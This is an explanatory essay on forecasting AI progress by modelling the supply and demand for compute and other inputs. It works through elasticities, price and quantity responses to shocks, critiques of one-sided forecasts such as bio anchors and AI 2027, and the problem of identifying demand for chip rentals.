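# Forecasting AI progress when input supply and demand both respond to shocks

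## How AI forecasts use inputs, and what it means for supply to respond

AI forecasters try to estimate what AI systems will be able to do at future dates and how widely people will use them. Many quantitative forecasts start by projecting how much computing capacity, electricity, data and research talent AI developers will have, then use a rule, usually fitted to past data, to convert those inputs into capability. But somebody has to produce each input and somebody else has to pay for it, so the quantity developers get depends on its price, and the price depends on how much everyone wants to buy. Economists analyse this with supply and demand, and one short formula contains most of what a forecaster needs from that theory.

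### From chips to capability

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, specialised processors that need data centres to house them and electricity to run them. A company that lacks one of these inputs gains little from more of the others. Economists call the input that currently limits total output the binding constraint. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the binding constraint was most often electricity in 2024 and 2025 and became chips in 2026. This shortage of chips is why the question of supply is now urgent.

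Chips differ in speed, so forecasters need a common unit of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses H100-equivalents in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips are equivalent to 2.3 million H100s.

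Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so forecasters multiply compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it and call the product effective compute. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, doubling software efficiency improves performance as much as doubling physical compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects rough estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic progress in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text) has added another threefold gain a year. Multiplied together, these give twelve- to fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute. The figure for algorithmic progress is much less certain than the one for compute, and other estimates in the same collection range from 1.5-fold a year for small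 models to tenfold for the whole development process.

Cunningham and colleagues draw the rest of the chain as a graph. Human researchers, compute for experiments, and AI systems that do research all produce better algorithms. Algorithms, training compute and data then produce capability. Capability brings in revenue and investment, which buy more chips and data, and the loop repeats. A shortage of good data can limit capability, though some researchers think most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the existing supply. Talent affects capability through algorithms, and it limits progress to the extent that AI agents can do only some parts of a researcher's job.

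The effect each arrow in the graph represents can be much less than proportional. For example, in the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses compute, an input, to forecast a measure of capability called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. In the paper's model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research and training compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the doubling time would increase to fourteen months. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which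 growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that agents will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute continued on its earlier trend.

Those four years depend on the strong assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. The supporting experiment covers only two families of models. Still, a forecaster who accepts anything like this rule needs to know what determines the path of compute.

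### How developers divide their compute

A developer uses compute to train the models it releases (final training runs), to run experiments and do other research, and to serve users (inference). Final training runs take a small share of research and development (R&D) spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. They found that the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

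Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion that year on serving users, which presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. So roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending went to serving users and two thirds to research other than final training runs. More recent accounts are less detailed. TechSpot reported research and development spending of $19.18 billion in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. Both figures include more than compute, but research still appears to have cost much more than serving users.

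None of these shares is constant. CNAS points out that a company short of compute can tighten usage limits, raise its prices, cut research or train smaller models. Each choice shifts compute between uses. The uses also change. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. A projection of total compute is therefore not enough to project training compute.

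### Supply, demand and elasticity

A demand curve gives the quantity buyers want at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity sellers offer. The market settles at the equilibrium price, where the two quantities match. A shock is an unexpected change, such as a factory fire or a surge in AI use, that shifts one of the curves.

*Shifts in demand and supply*, from CORE Econ's free economics textbook, describes a market for books that initially settles at 24 books and a price of $8. When demand rises, buyers want more books at $8 than sellers offer, so the price climbs to $10, where sellers offer 32. Sales rise by less than demand did because some buyers who would have bought at $8 don't buy at $10.

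The size of the difference depends on elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *n*, is the percentage fall in the quantity demanded when the price rises by 1%, written here as a positive number. Elasticities vary widely between goods. *5.3 Elasticity and Pricing*, from an OpenStax textbook, lists estimated demand elasticities of 0.20 for electricity and 1.44 for computers. A 10% price rise would therefore cut purchases of electricity by about 2% and purchases of computers by about 14%.

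### How much of a demand shift becomes quantity

Suppose demand shifts by *d*, measured in logs: *d* is the natural logarithm of the quantity buyers now want at the old price divided by the quantity they wanted before. For small shifts this is close to the percentage change. Let the price then rise by *p*, also in logs. Sellers offer *e*·*p* more than before. Buyers want *d* − *n*·*p* more than before, because the higher price takes back part of the shift. The market clears when the two are equal:

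*e*·*p* = *d* − *n*·*p*

Solving for *p*, and multiplying by *e* to get the quantity, gives

change in price = *d*/(*e* + *n*)

change in quantity = *e*·*d*/(*e* + *n*)

If demand rises by 10% and both elasticities equal 1, price and quantity each rise by about 5%. Extra output meets half of the new demand, and the higher price eliminates the other half. Similarly, if sellers offer *s* more at every price, the quantity rises by *n*·*s*/(*e* + *n*) and the price falls by *s*/(*e* + *n*).

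Using logs matters when shifts are large, as they usually are in AI. *3.2 Supply and Demand Changes*, a textbook chapter, derives the same result and gives the exact version for constant elasticities, in which the price is multiplied by the demand ratio raised to the power 1/(*e* + *n*). The log formula matches this exactly, but plain percentages are inaccurate for large shifts. If demand triples and both elasticities are 1, plain percentages give a 100% rise in both price and quantity, when both are actually multiplied by the square root of three, a rise of 73%.

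Tripling is a realistic size. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Suppose every buyer of compute tripled its budget at once and spent all of it whatever the price. Buyers with fixed budgets have a demand elasticity of exactly 1, so the outcome depends only on supply:

| Elasticity of supply | Quantity of compute | Price of compute |
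|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 3.0 |
| 0.2 | × 1.2 | × 2.5 |
| 1 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| 5 | × 2.5 | × 1.2 |
| unlimited | × 3.0 | unchanged |

Total spending triples in every row, so a forecaster who knows only that budgets have tripled cannot tell whether compute will also triple or stay the same.

The formula gives changes relative to what would have happened without the shock. Compute normally gets cheaper every year as hardware improves, so in a shortage its price may still fall, but more slowly than usual.

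### Short run and long run

Elasticities depend on how long people have to react. In the short run capacity is fixed, and producers can do little except run their existing plants harder, but in the long run they can build new ones. According to CNAS, a new fabrication plant for advanced chips takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Buyers also adjust slowly, because they need time to find substitutes or redesign their products. As a result, a shock tends to change prices before it changes quantities.

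OpenStax uses the 1973 oil embargo to illustrate how buyers respond. In the short run, the cut in supply raises the price from $12 to $25 a barrel but reduces American consumption only from 17 to 16 million barrels a day. In the long run, when demand is more flexible, the same cut raises the price only to $14 and reduces consumption to 13 million. The implied elasticities of demand are about 0.08 in the short run and 1.7 in the long run. The figures are stylised, but they fit the history. Americans used 15.3 million barrels a day in 1983, less than in 1973, even though the economy was about a quarter larger.

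On the supply side, suppose the same 10% demand shift occurs with a demand elasticity of 1, and the supply elasticity is 0.2 at first and 2 once new plants open (both supply elasticities are illustrative). At first, the price rises by about 8% and the quantity by less than 2%. Once the plants open, the price is about 3% above its original level and the quantity is nearly 7% above. Using one supply elasticity for both periods would give the wrong result for at least one of them.

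### One-sided and two-sided forecasts

When *e* = 0, quantity does not change and price rises by *d*/*n*. As *e* grows without limit, *e*/(*e* + *n*) approaches 1, so the rise in quantity approaches *d* and the rise in price approaches zero. *6.6 Shifts in Supply and Demand Curves* explains that a demand shift mainly changes quantity when the supply curve is flat.

Many AI forecasts assume either that the supply of compute doesn't respond to demand or that it responds without limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, total compute doubles every six months whatever buyers are willing to pay. A surge in demand would add no chips, so supply has an elasticity of zero around that rising path. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's projected spending into compute by assuming that operations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. Twice the budget would buy twice the compute at the same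 trend price, so supply is in effect infinitely elastic.

Both forecasts are one-sided, meaning they model either the demand for an input or its supply and take the other as given. A forecaster can also make this mistake from the supply side, by adding up planned factories and assuming that buyers will take all the output at any price. In a two-sided forecast, supply and demand together determine an input's quantity and price. Epoch AI's GATE model is partly two-sided, because in it making many chips quickly raises their cost, and an increase in investment buys a proportionally smaller increase in compute.

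A one-sided forecast can be good enough. It is reasonable to assume fixed supply over the next few months, or unlimited supply for a buyer too small to move the price. Cunningham and colleagues use the small-buyer case to describe a single AI firm that grows and buys more chips "without substantially altering factor prices". Assuming unlimited supply for the whole industry can cause large errors. If the true supply elasticity is 0.2 and the demand elasticity is 1, such a forecast overstates the log change in quantity sixfold.

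OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so it could grow faster than total supply by outbidding others. If the whole market's supply elasticity is *e*, a buyer with a share *σ* of the market, facing rivals with the same demand elasticity *n*, has an effective supply elasticity of (*e* + (1 − *σ*)·*n*)/*σ*. With *e* = 0.2, *n* = 1 and a share of one eighth, this is 8.6. Long-term contracts, which tie up much chip and memory capacity, would lower the figure in practice. But the gap between 8.6 and 0.2 is wide enough that each developer's expansion plan could look affordable on its own even if all the plans together required far more compute than the industry could make.

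## Finding out what an existing forecast assumes about supply

Few AI forecasts contain a supply curve, so a reader has to infer what they assume about supply. A simple test is to work out how the forecast would change if every buyer's budget doubled, or if an earthquake instead destroyed a fifth of the industry's capacity. In a two-sided forecast, either shock changes both the quantity and the price of compute. If either shock leaves the quantity or the price unchanged, the forecast is one-sided.

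### Four supply assumptions

In a market with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1 (both illustrative), doubling every budget raises the quantity of compute by 26% and its price by 59%, by the formula in the previous section. Losing a fifth of capacity cuts the quantity by only 14%, because the price rises by 16% and the remaining producers make more. One-sided forecasts make one of four assumptions instead of modeling both supply and demand.

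In a **fixed-quantity** forecast, the forecaster sets the amount of compute, or its growth rate, regardless of what buyers will pay. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a fixed growth rate, with compute doubling every six months.

**Unlimited quantity at a trend price.** The forecaster projects a budget and divides it by a price that falls on a schedule.

With an **outside path**, the forecaster takes the quantity from another source, usually manufacturers' expansion plans. As with a fixed quantity, new demand cannot change it. But manufacturers based those plans on the demand they expected, so the path already includes their response to that demand and leaves out only their response to surprises.

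Some forecasts set a physical ceiling on supply by estimating the most that factories, power grids and engineering could deliver. They in effect assume that supply meets any demand up to that ceiling and cannot grow beyond it.

| Supply assumption | Forecast quantity if budgets double (correct answer: +26%) | Forecast quantity if producers lose a fifth of capacity (correct answer: −14%) |
|---|---|---|
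| Fixed quantity | No change: too low | −20%: too low |
| Unlimited at a trend price | +100%: too high | No change: too high |
| Outside path | No change: too low, unless the plans anticipated the surge | No change until someone revises the plans: too high |
| Physical ceiling | Below the ceiling, up to +100%: too high. At the ceiling, no change: too low | Ceiling still above demand, no change: too high. Demand already at the ceiling, −20%: too low |

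If demand falls instead, the errors in the middle column reverse, so a fixed-quantity forecast predicts too much compute and a trend-price forecast predicts too little.

### Budgets divided by a trend price

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used the human brain and evolution to guess how much compute the training would take, and then projected how much a developer could buy. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary on which Cotra gave feedback, the projection assumes that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. It also assumes that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

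Together these trends make affordable compute grow about 1.9-fold a year. If spending doubled every year instead, compute would grow 2.6-fold a year and its price would follow the same path. The 1% cap eventually slows growth by limiting how much buyers are willing to spend, but chips never run short in the forecast.

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model has the same structure but uses ranges instead of single values. For each simulated year, it multiplies investment by the computation a dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency, then checks whether the product exceeds the requirement for transformative AI. The computation a dollar buys is a leading chip's speed times its useful life, divided by a chip price of $5,000, which is the same in every year and every simulation.

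Investment in this model follows a curve that a reader could mistake for a supply response. If *S* is spending on its past trend and *L* is the most that society would spend on one training run, investment is

*L*·(1 − e^(−*S*/*L*))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. When *S* is half of *L*, doubling *S* raises investment by only 61%. The spending limit causes the whole shortfall, though it looks like the effect of scarce chips. Each dollar spent still buys the same amount of computation.

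### Suppliers' plans as an outside path

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very fast AI progress. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), projects that the world's stock of compute will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. In this projection, each year chips become 1.35 times as efficient and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area.

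The second figure comes from the two steps that Dean expected to limit production: advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one AI chip, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that does most of this packaging, had announced plans to expand capacity 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected TSMC to beat its plan and double capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The estimate for memory uses the same method.

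Dean did not expect TSMC to expand "too aggressively", because TSMC expected AI demand to grow by 50% a year. The supply path therefore includes TSMC's own forecast of demand. If its customers want much more than that, the path will not change unless someone revises it.

Prices mostly follow a schedule too. The cost of owning one H100-equivalent falls from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027. But Dean adjusted for demand in a footnote, assuming that competition for chips would raise prices in 2027, so computation per dollar would improve only 1.2-fold that year instead of about 1.5-fold. This is only half of a two-sided forecast, because demand raises the price but the higher price does not lead to more packaging lines or memory.

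The forecast handles competition between companies better. The leading developer's compute grows 40-fold by the end of 2027 because total compute grows tenfold and the developer's share of it grows fourfold, and smaller buyers get crowded out. A surge in one company's demand can therefore change who gets the chips, but the total supply doesn't respond to demand.

Forecasters who use someone else's projection can also take on its assumptions. For example, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates each region's share of AI compute until 2031, draws heavily on Dean's projection.

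### Physical ceilings

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from 2024, estimates the largest training run that will be technically feasible by 2030. The answer is about 2×10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimate comes from four separate ceilings:

| Limit | Largest feasible training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
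|---|---|
| Electricity | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Epoch AI left the question of whether anyone would pay for such a run outside the study's scope.

The electricity ceiling shows how much a "physical" limit can depend on economics. US data centres could draw about 40 gigawatts in 2024. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts by utilities and analysts, would bring this to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Other computing would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might use 8 of those for a single training run.

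Yet Epoch AI also calculated that developers could afford new power stations themselves, for about 40% of what they would spend on chips in 2030. The researchers doubted that money could overcome slow grid connections and decade-long waits for transmission lines, so they conservatively kept to the forecasts. Their ceiling therefore reflects what utilities and analysts expected the industry to build, which makes it close to an outside path.

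Spending appears only indirectly. In the simulations, growth in chip production and growth in data-centre power have a correlation of 0.5, because heavy investment in one would probably come with heavy investment in the other. But investment is not a variable, so a reader cannot raise it and see how capacity changes.

Epoch AI's later analysis, *How Big Could an AI Manhattan Project Get*, changes the spending assumption. In its scenario, the US government pools private companies' compute and spends a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The project reaches 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, three years earlier than in the 2024 study. Pooling explains some of the difference, but the comparison still shows that the date when a ceiling is reached depends on how much someone will spend.

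The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies on the 2024 study for its view that chip production is unlikely to stop training compute from growing at its current rate until 2030, "if investment is sustained". It names future investment as a major source of uncertainty and warns that companies might cut spending sharply if revenue disappoints. This is more careful than stating a ceiling alone, but it treats investment and capacity as separate questions. A fall in investment would at first lower chip prices, which would partly offset the effect on compute, but it would then discourage manufacturers from building the capacity that the ceiling assumes.

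Bengio and colleagues also pointed out that a large company can sustain its growth by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, though large companies cannot all do this at once.

### The Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model in full

Whitfill and colleagues converted compute into time horizons, the measure of task length introduced in the previous section. Their model needs a closer look because its rule for capability and its assumption about supply are easy to confuse. It has two equations. Let *Y* be the time horizon at 50% success, *C* training compute, *E* compute for experiments, and *A* the efficiency of algorithms. Then

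*Y* = *F*(*A*·*C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) · *E*^*λ*

In the first equation, the time horizon is a function *F* of effective training compute. The second gives the speed at which algorithms improve, which rises with more experiments by an amount that depends on *λ*. A positive *β* means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. Neither equation includes researchers' labour.

Write *g*(*X*) for the growth rate of any quantity *X*, measured in logs per year. The first equation implies

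*g*(*Y*) = *γ*·[*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]

where *γ* is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms unchanged.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that *g*(*A*) is proportional to *A*^(−*β*) · *E*^*λ*. This expression stays constant only when *β*·*g*(*A*) = *λ*·*g*(*E*). If algorithms improve more slowly than that, the expression rises and they speed up; if they improve faster, it falls and they slow down. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at

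*g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*)·*g*(*E*)

Because compute has been growing so fast, half of any gap closes within months. Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research and development compute, *R*. Both then grow at the same rate as *R*, so

*g*(*Y*) = *γ*·(1 + *λ*/*β*)·*g*(*R*)

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate, so the multiplier *γ*·(1 + *λ*/*β*) must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. With the paper's values of 0.454 for *γ* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, the multiplier is about 0.89. This fits OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. But the record contains only one growth rate, so we can't tell from it what would happen at a slower one, and that prediction comes from the equations.

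#### Testing the link between compute and time horizon

If *γ* is constant, models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted in logs, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on the task suite of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, but their runs were less careful than METR's usually are. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks.

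They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants did not (the shared-slope R²).

The largest models fell below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the bigger models had too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction error), which raised the R² to 0.949.

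A curve with diminishing returns fits better still, at 0.972, and increases the projected delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The paper treats the experiment as consistent with the theory but not decisive. The experiment covers only the step from training compute to time horizon, and does not test whether running more experiments improves algorithms at the assumed rate.

#### Where the rule could fail

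The appendices relax two assumptions. One change adds human researchers to the second equation, which makes little difference. With them included, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The other assumption, that training and experiments keep constant shares of compute, matters more. The rule still holds when the shares change if experiments' share is about *λ*/*β* times training's, which here means a nearly even split. Whitfill and colleagues considered that plausible, but Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's total in 2024. The rule therefore needs training and experiments to grow at similar rates, though a moderate difference causes only a small error. If their growth rates differ by 0.2 in logs, the error in time-horizon growth is roughly 6% at recent rates of compute growth.

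#### The compute path and the delays

The forecast calculates OpenAI's compute separately, from the company's own spending projection and the trend in computation per dollar, so prices don't respond to anything in the forecast. The spending projection ends in 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. The projection also dates quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier Labs Don't Use Most AI Compute*, OpenAI has since forecast data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

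In the 2025 projection, slower compute growth delays month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability (2033 instead of 2029) and by seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that time horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows. If the horizon's growth rate halved, each remaining doubling would take fourteen months instead of seven. A milestone seven doublings away would then slip by about four years, and one twelve doublings away by seven.

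A price response could change these delays in either direction, depending on why spending slows:

- **Only OpenAI slows down.** The market price hardly changes, so the trend price is a reasonable assumption.
- **All developers lose enthusiasm.** Chips become cheaper than the trend, and each dollar buys more. Suppose the slowdown in spending would halve compute growth at the trend price. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, compute growth falls by only a third. The doubling time rises to ten and a half months instead of fourteen, which cuts the delay in half.
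- **New capacity takes longer to build.** Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* gives a reason of this kind. Chips then cost more than the trend, each dollar buys less, and the delay is longer than the model predicts.

### The case for leaving supply out

A forecaster may still have good reasons to use a one-sided model. The proportionality rule needs only one ratio from past data and one path for compute, while a two-sided forecast needs short-run and long-run elasticities for both supply and demand. Errors in estimating these elasticities could easily be larger than the error from leaving them out.

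Simple models are also easier to check and modify. Whitfill and colleagues released a web app that turns any compute path into a path for time horizons. Users can enter the compute path in dollars, which the app converts at the trend price, or directly in FLOP. Someone whose compute forecast models both supply and demand can therefore enter it in FLOP, keeping the capability rule and replacing only the supply assumption.

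One-sided forecasts can also be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, found that Cotra had come close on both spending and the price of compute. Cotra's large error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%, and a detailed model of chip supply would not have fixed that.

Extrapolation works in such periods because steady growth in supply and demand produces a steady trend in price. Suppose the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1 and budgets grow 1.8-fold a year, while better chips and new factories let sellers offer 3.3 times as much each year at an unchanged price. The price of compute then falls by 26% a year and the quantity grows 2.4-fold. A forecaster who extended the price trend would be right every year without knowing either elasticity.

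### The Lucas critique

If budgets then start growing 2.5-fold a year, the price falls by only 13% a year and compute grows 2.9-fold. The forecaster who still expects the price to fall by 26% predicts 3.4-fold growth. This forecast is too high because the old price trend depended on both buyers and sellers, and buyers now behave differently even though the technology hasn't changed.

The economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A relation fitted to past data reflects how people behaved under the policies and expectations of the time. A new policy changes their behaviour, so the relation can fail when used to predict that policy's effects. The usual example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. If a government keeps inflation permanently high to lower unemployment, workers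 and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and most of the gain in employment disappears.

When Epoch AI published the Direct Approach model, it called the model "fundamentally extrapolative" and contrasted it with models that represent the economic processes behind the trends.

The critique also applies to the proportionality rule. Its multiplier was constant while companies' compute was growing rapidly and they divided it in a certain way. A company facing a shortage might protect its best experiments, cut back on large training runs, or assign more researchers to efficiency. Each choice could change the multiplier during the slowdown the model is meant to forecast.

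A two-sided model can also be wrong, because elasticities depend on expectations. A memory manufacturer that expects high prices to last a year will add little capacity, but it may build a new plant if it has a five-year purchase contract. An elasticity estimated from short-lived booms would therefore understate how much supply would grow if a government or a group of developers guaranteed to buy the output for years.

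## Estimating demand for compute and separating it from supply

Developers want compute because it helps them sell other products, now or later. Economists call this derived demand. To model it, a forecaster needs to know what buyers expect AI to earn and how much less compute they would buy if it cost more. The forecaster can't read this price response directly from past prices and quantities, because supply was changing at the same time.

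### Serving, research and training

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose compute accounts for half the price of a token, and the price of compute rises by 10%. If developers pass on the increase, the price of tokens rises by 5%. If the elasticity of demand for tokens is 0.8, users buy 4% fewer tokens, and developers need 4% less compute to serve them. The elasticity of demand for serving compute is therefore 0.4. In general, it is *k*·*m*, where *k* is compute's share of the token price and *m* is the elasticity of demand for tokens.

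This is a minimum, because developers can also switch users to smaller models, improve their software, or cut use without changing a listed price. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic set stricter usage limits at peak hours, according to CNAS.

Research compute has no customers to share its cost, so its budget depends on what investors will provide and what future models might earn. If a company fixes this budget in dollars, its demand for research compute has a price elasticity of 1. A company that fears falling behind may spend more when prices rise to protect its experiments, which lowers the elasticity. Final training runs need large blocks of compute, and a developer facing higher prices can delay a run, shrink it or use older chips. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that H100s can still be the best value for training when the newest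 systems are better for serving large models.

Long contracts complicate all three uses. Large AI developers often rent clusters for four or five years, so a price rise doesn't change their bills. But it raises what they could earn by subletting the chips, and SemiAnalysis heard of renters doing this with parts of their clusters. A company that can sublet should treat the market price as its cost, regardless of its contract price.

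The overall elasticity is the average of the elasticities for serving, research and final training runs, weighted by their shares of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that these elasticities are 0.4, 1 and 0.5. In 2024, OpenAI used roughly a quarter of its compute for serving, two thirds for research and the small remainder for final training runs, which gives an average of about 0.8. If serving took half the compute, with the extra share coming from research, the average would be about 0.66.

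### Revenue, credit and uncertainty

CNAS reported in May that five companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. AI revenue is much smaller but growing fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April. By August it had reached $47 billion and OpenAI's had passed $40 billion, according to *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC. The five companies also earn money from AI in other ways, but spending on this scale only makes sense if revenue keeps growing.

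A simple rule connects expected revenue to investment. Buying a chip is worthwhile if its yearly rent, after running costs, exceeds

purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value)

A chip that costs $40,000 including its share of the server, loses a fifth of its value each year, and is financed at 8% (illustrative figures) must earn $11,200 a year, or $1.28 an hour if it never stands idle. The required hourly earnings rise to $1.46 if the interest rate is 12%, and to $1.89 if the rate stays at 8% but the chip's useful life is three years instead of five. In this example, doubt about how long chips will stay useful discourages investment more than a large rise in interest rates does.

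Credit matters most for neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. SemiAnalysis explains that a neocloud with a five-year contract can borrow for the same period and avoid most of the risk of falling rents. A large cloud company sometimes guarantees the deal, which makes the loan cheaper. Other neoclouds built first and looked for tenants later. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that Morgan Stanley thinks up to $300 billion of bonds that finance neoclouds are vulnerable if token prices are lower than expected. If lenders withdrew, demand for chips would fall even if people used AI as much as before.

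Uncertainty can delay investment or bring it forward. A data centre is hard to resell, so a company unsure of its returns has reason to wait. But a company that expects chips to become more expensive or sell out has reason to buy early. SemiAnalysis saw this among neoclouds in early 2026, when rising prices led them to secure more hardware, which tightened supply and raised prices again. Some buyers may also place duplicate orders, so total orders can exceed real demand. Shortages can also keep spending below demand. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) judged that the big cloud companies would have spent even more if they could have got the chips.

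### Two moving curves

Each observed price and quantity is a point where a demand curve crosses a supply curve. If both curves move between two observations, a line through the two points matches neither curve. Economists call the task of recovering one curve from such data the identification problem.

The direction of the changes gives some information. Let *p* and *q* be the changes in log price and log quantity relative to what would have happened without a shock, and let *e* and *n* be the elasticities of supply and demand, as before. Rearranging the two curves gives the shifts in demand, *d*, and supply, *s*:

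*d* = *q* + *n*·*p*

*s* = *q* − *e*·*p*

If price and quantity both rise, *d* must be positive whatever the elasticities are. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Price | Quantity | What must have happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand rose | Whether supply rose or fell |
| Up | Down | Supply fell | Whether demand rose or fell |
| Down | Up | Supply rose | Whether demand rose or fell |
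| Down | Down | Demand fell | Whether supply rose or fell |

This sign test therefore establishes the direction of one shift and leaves the other open.

SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis sells this data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in the market, but CNAS also found historically high prices in figures from another firm, Silicon Data. Prices rose while production of AI computing power was more than tripling each year, so demand rose.

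Supply may have fallen short of its earlier path at the same time. Memory prices rose sharply in January 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. According to SemiAnalysis, some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters.

The estimates also depend on what rents would have been without the shock. Most observers had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. If rents would otherwise have fallen to $1.50, the shock raised them by 57%, compared with the 38% in the raw figures. If the shock also left the quantity of compute 5% below trend, and *n* is 1 and *e* is 0.2, the formulas imply that demand rose by 49% and supply fell by 13%. These inputs are guesses, but they show how a demand boom and a supply setback can both contribute to one price rise.

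Even the price is hard to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Companies that rent out chips on demand tend to keep prices fixed for months and let the number of idle chips vary, so their advertised prices lag behind the market. When every chip is taken, buyers want more than they can get at that price, so the observed quantity lies below the demand curve.

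### Memory costs as an instrument

To measure how demand responds to price, a forecaster needs what economists call an instrument, something that changes the price by shifting the supply curve and has no other connection with demand. The demand elasticity is then the fall in log quantity divided by the rise in log price, counting only the changes that the instrument caused.

Memory costs are a plausible instrument for compute. When memory gets more expensive, so do servers, which slows the growth of capacity and raises rents, but memory costs don't otherwise affect how much compute AI users want. If a jump in memory costs raised rents by 10% and cut the compute rented by 6%, the demand elasticity would be about 0.6.

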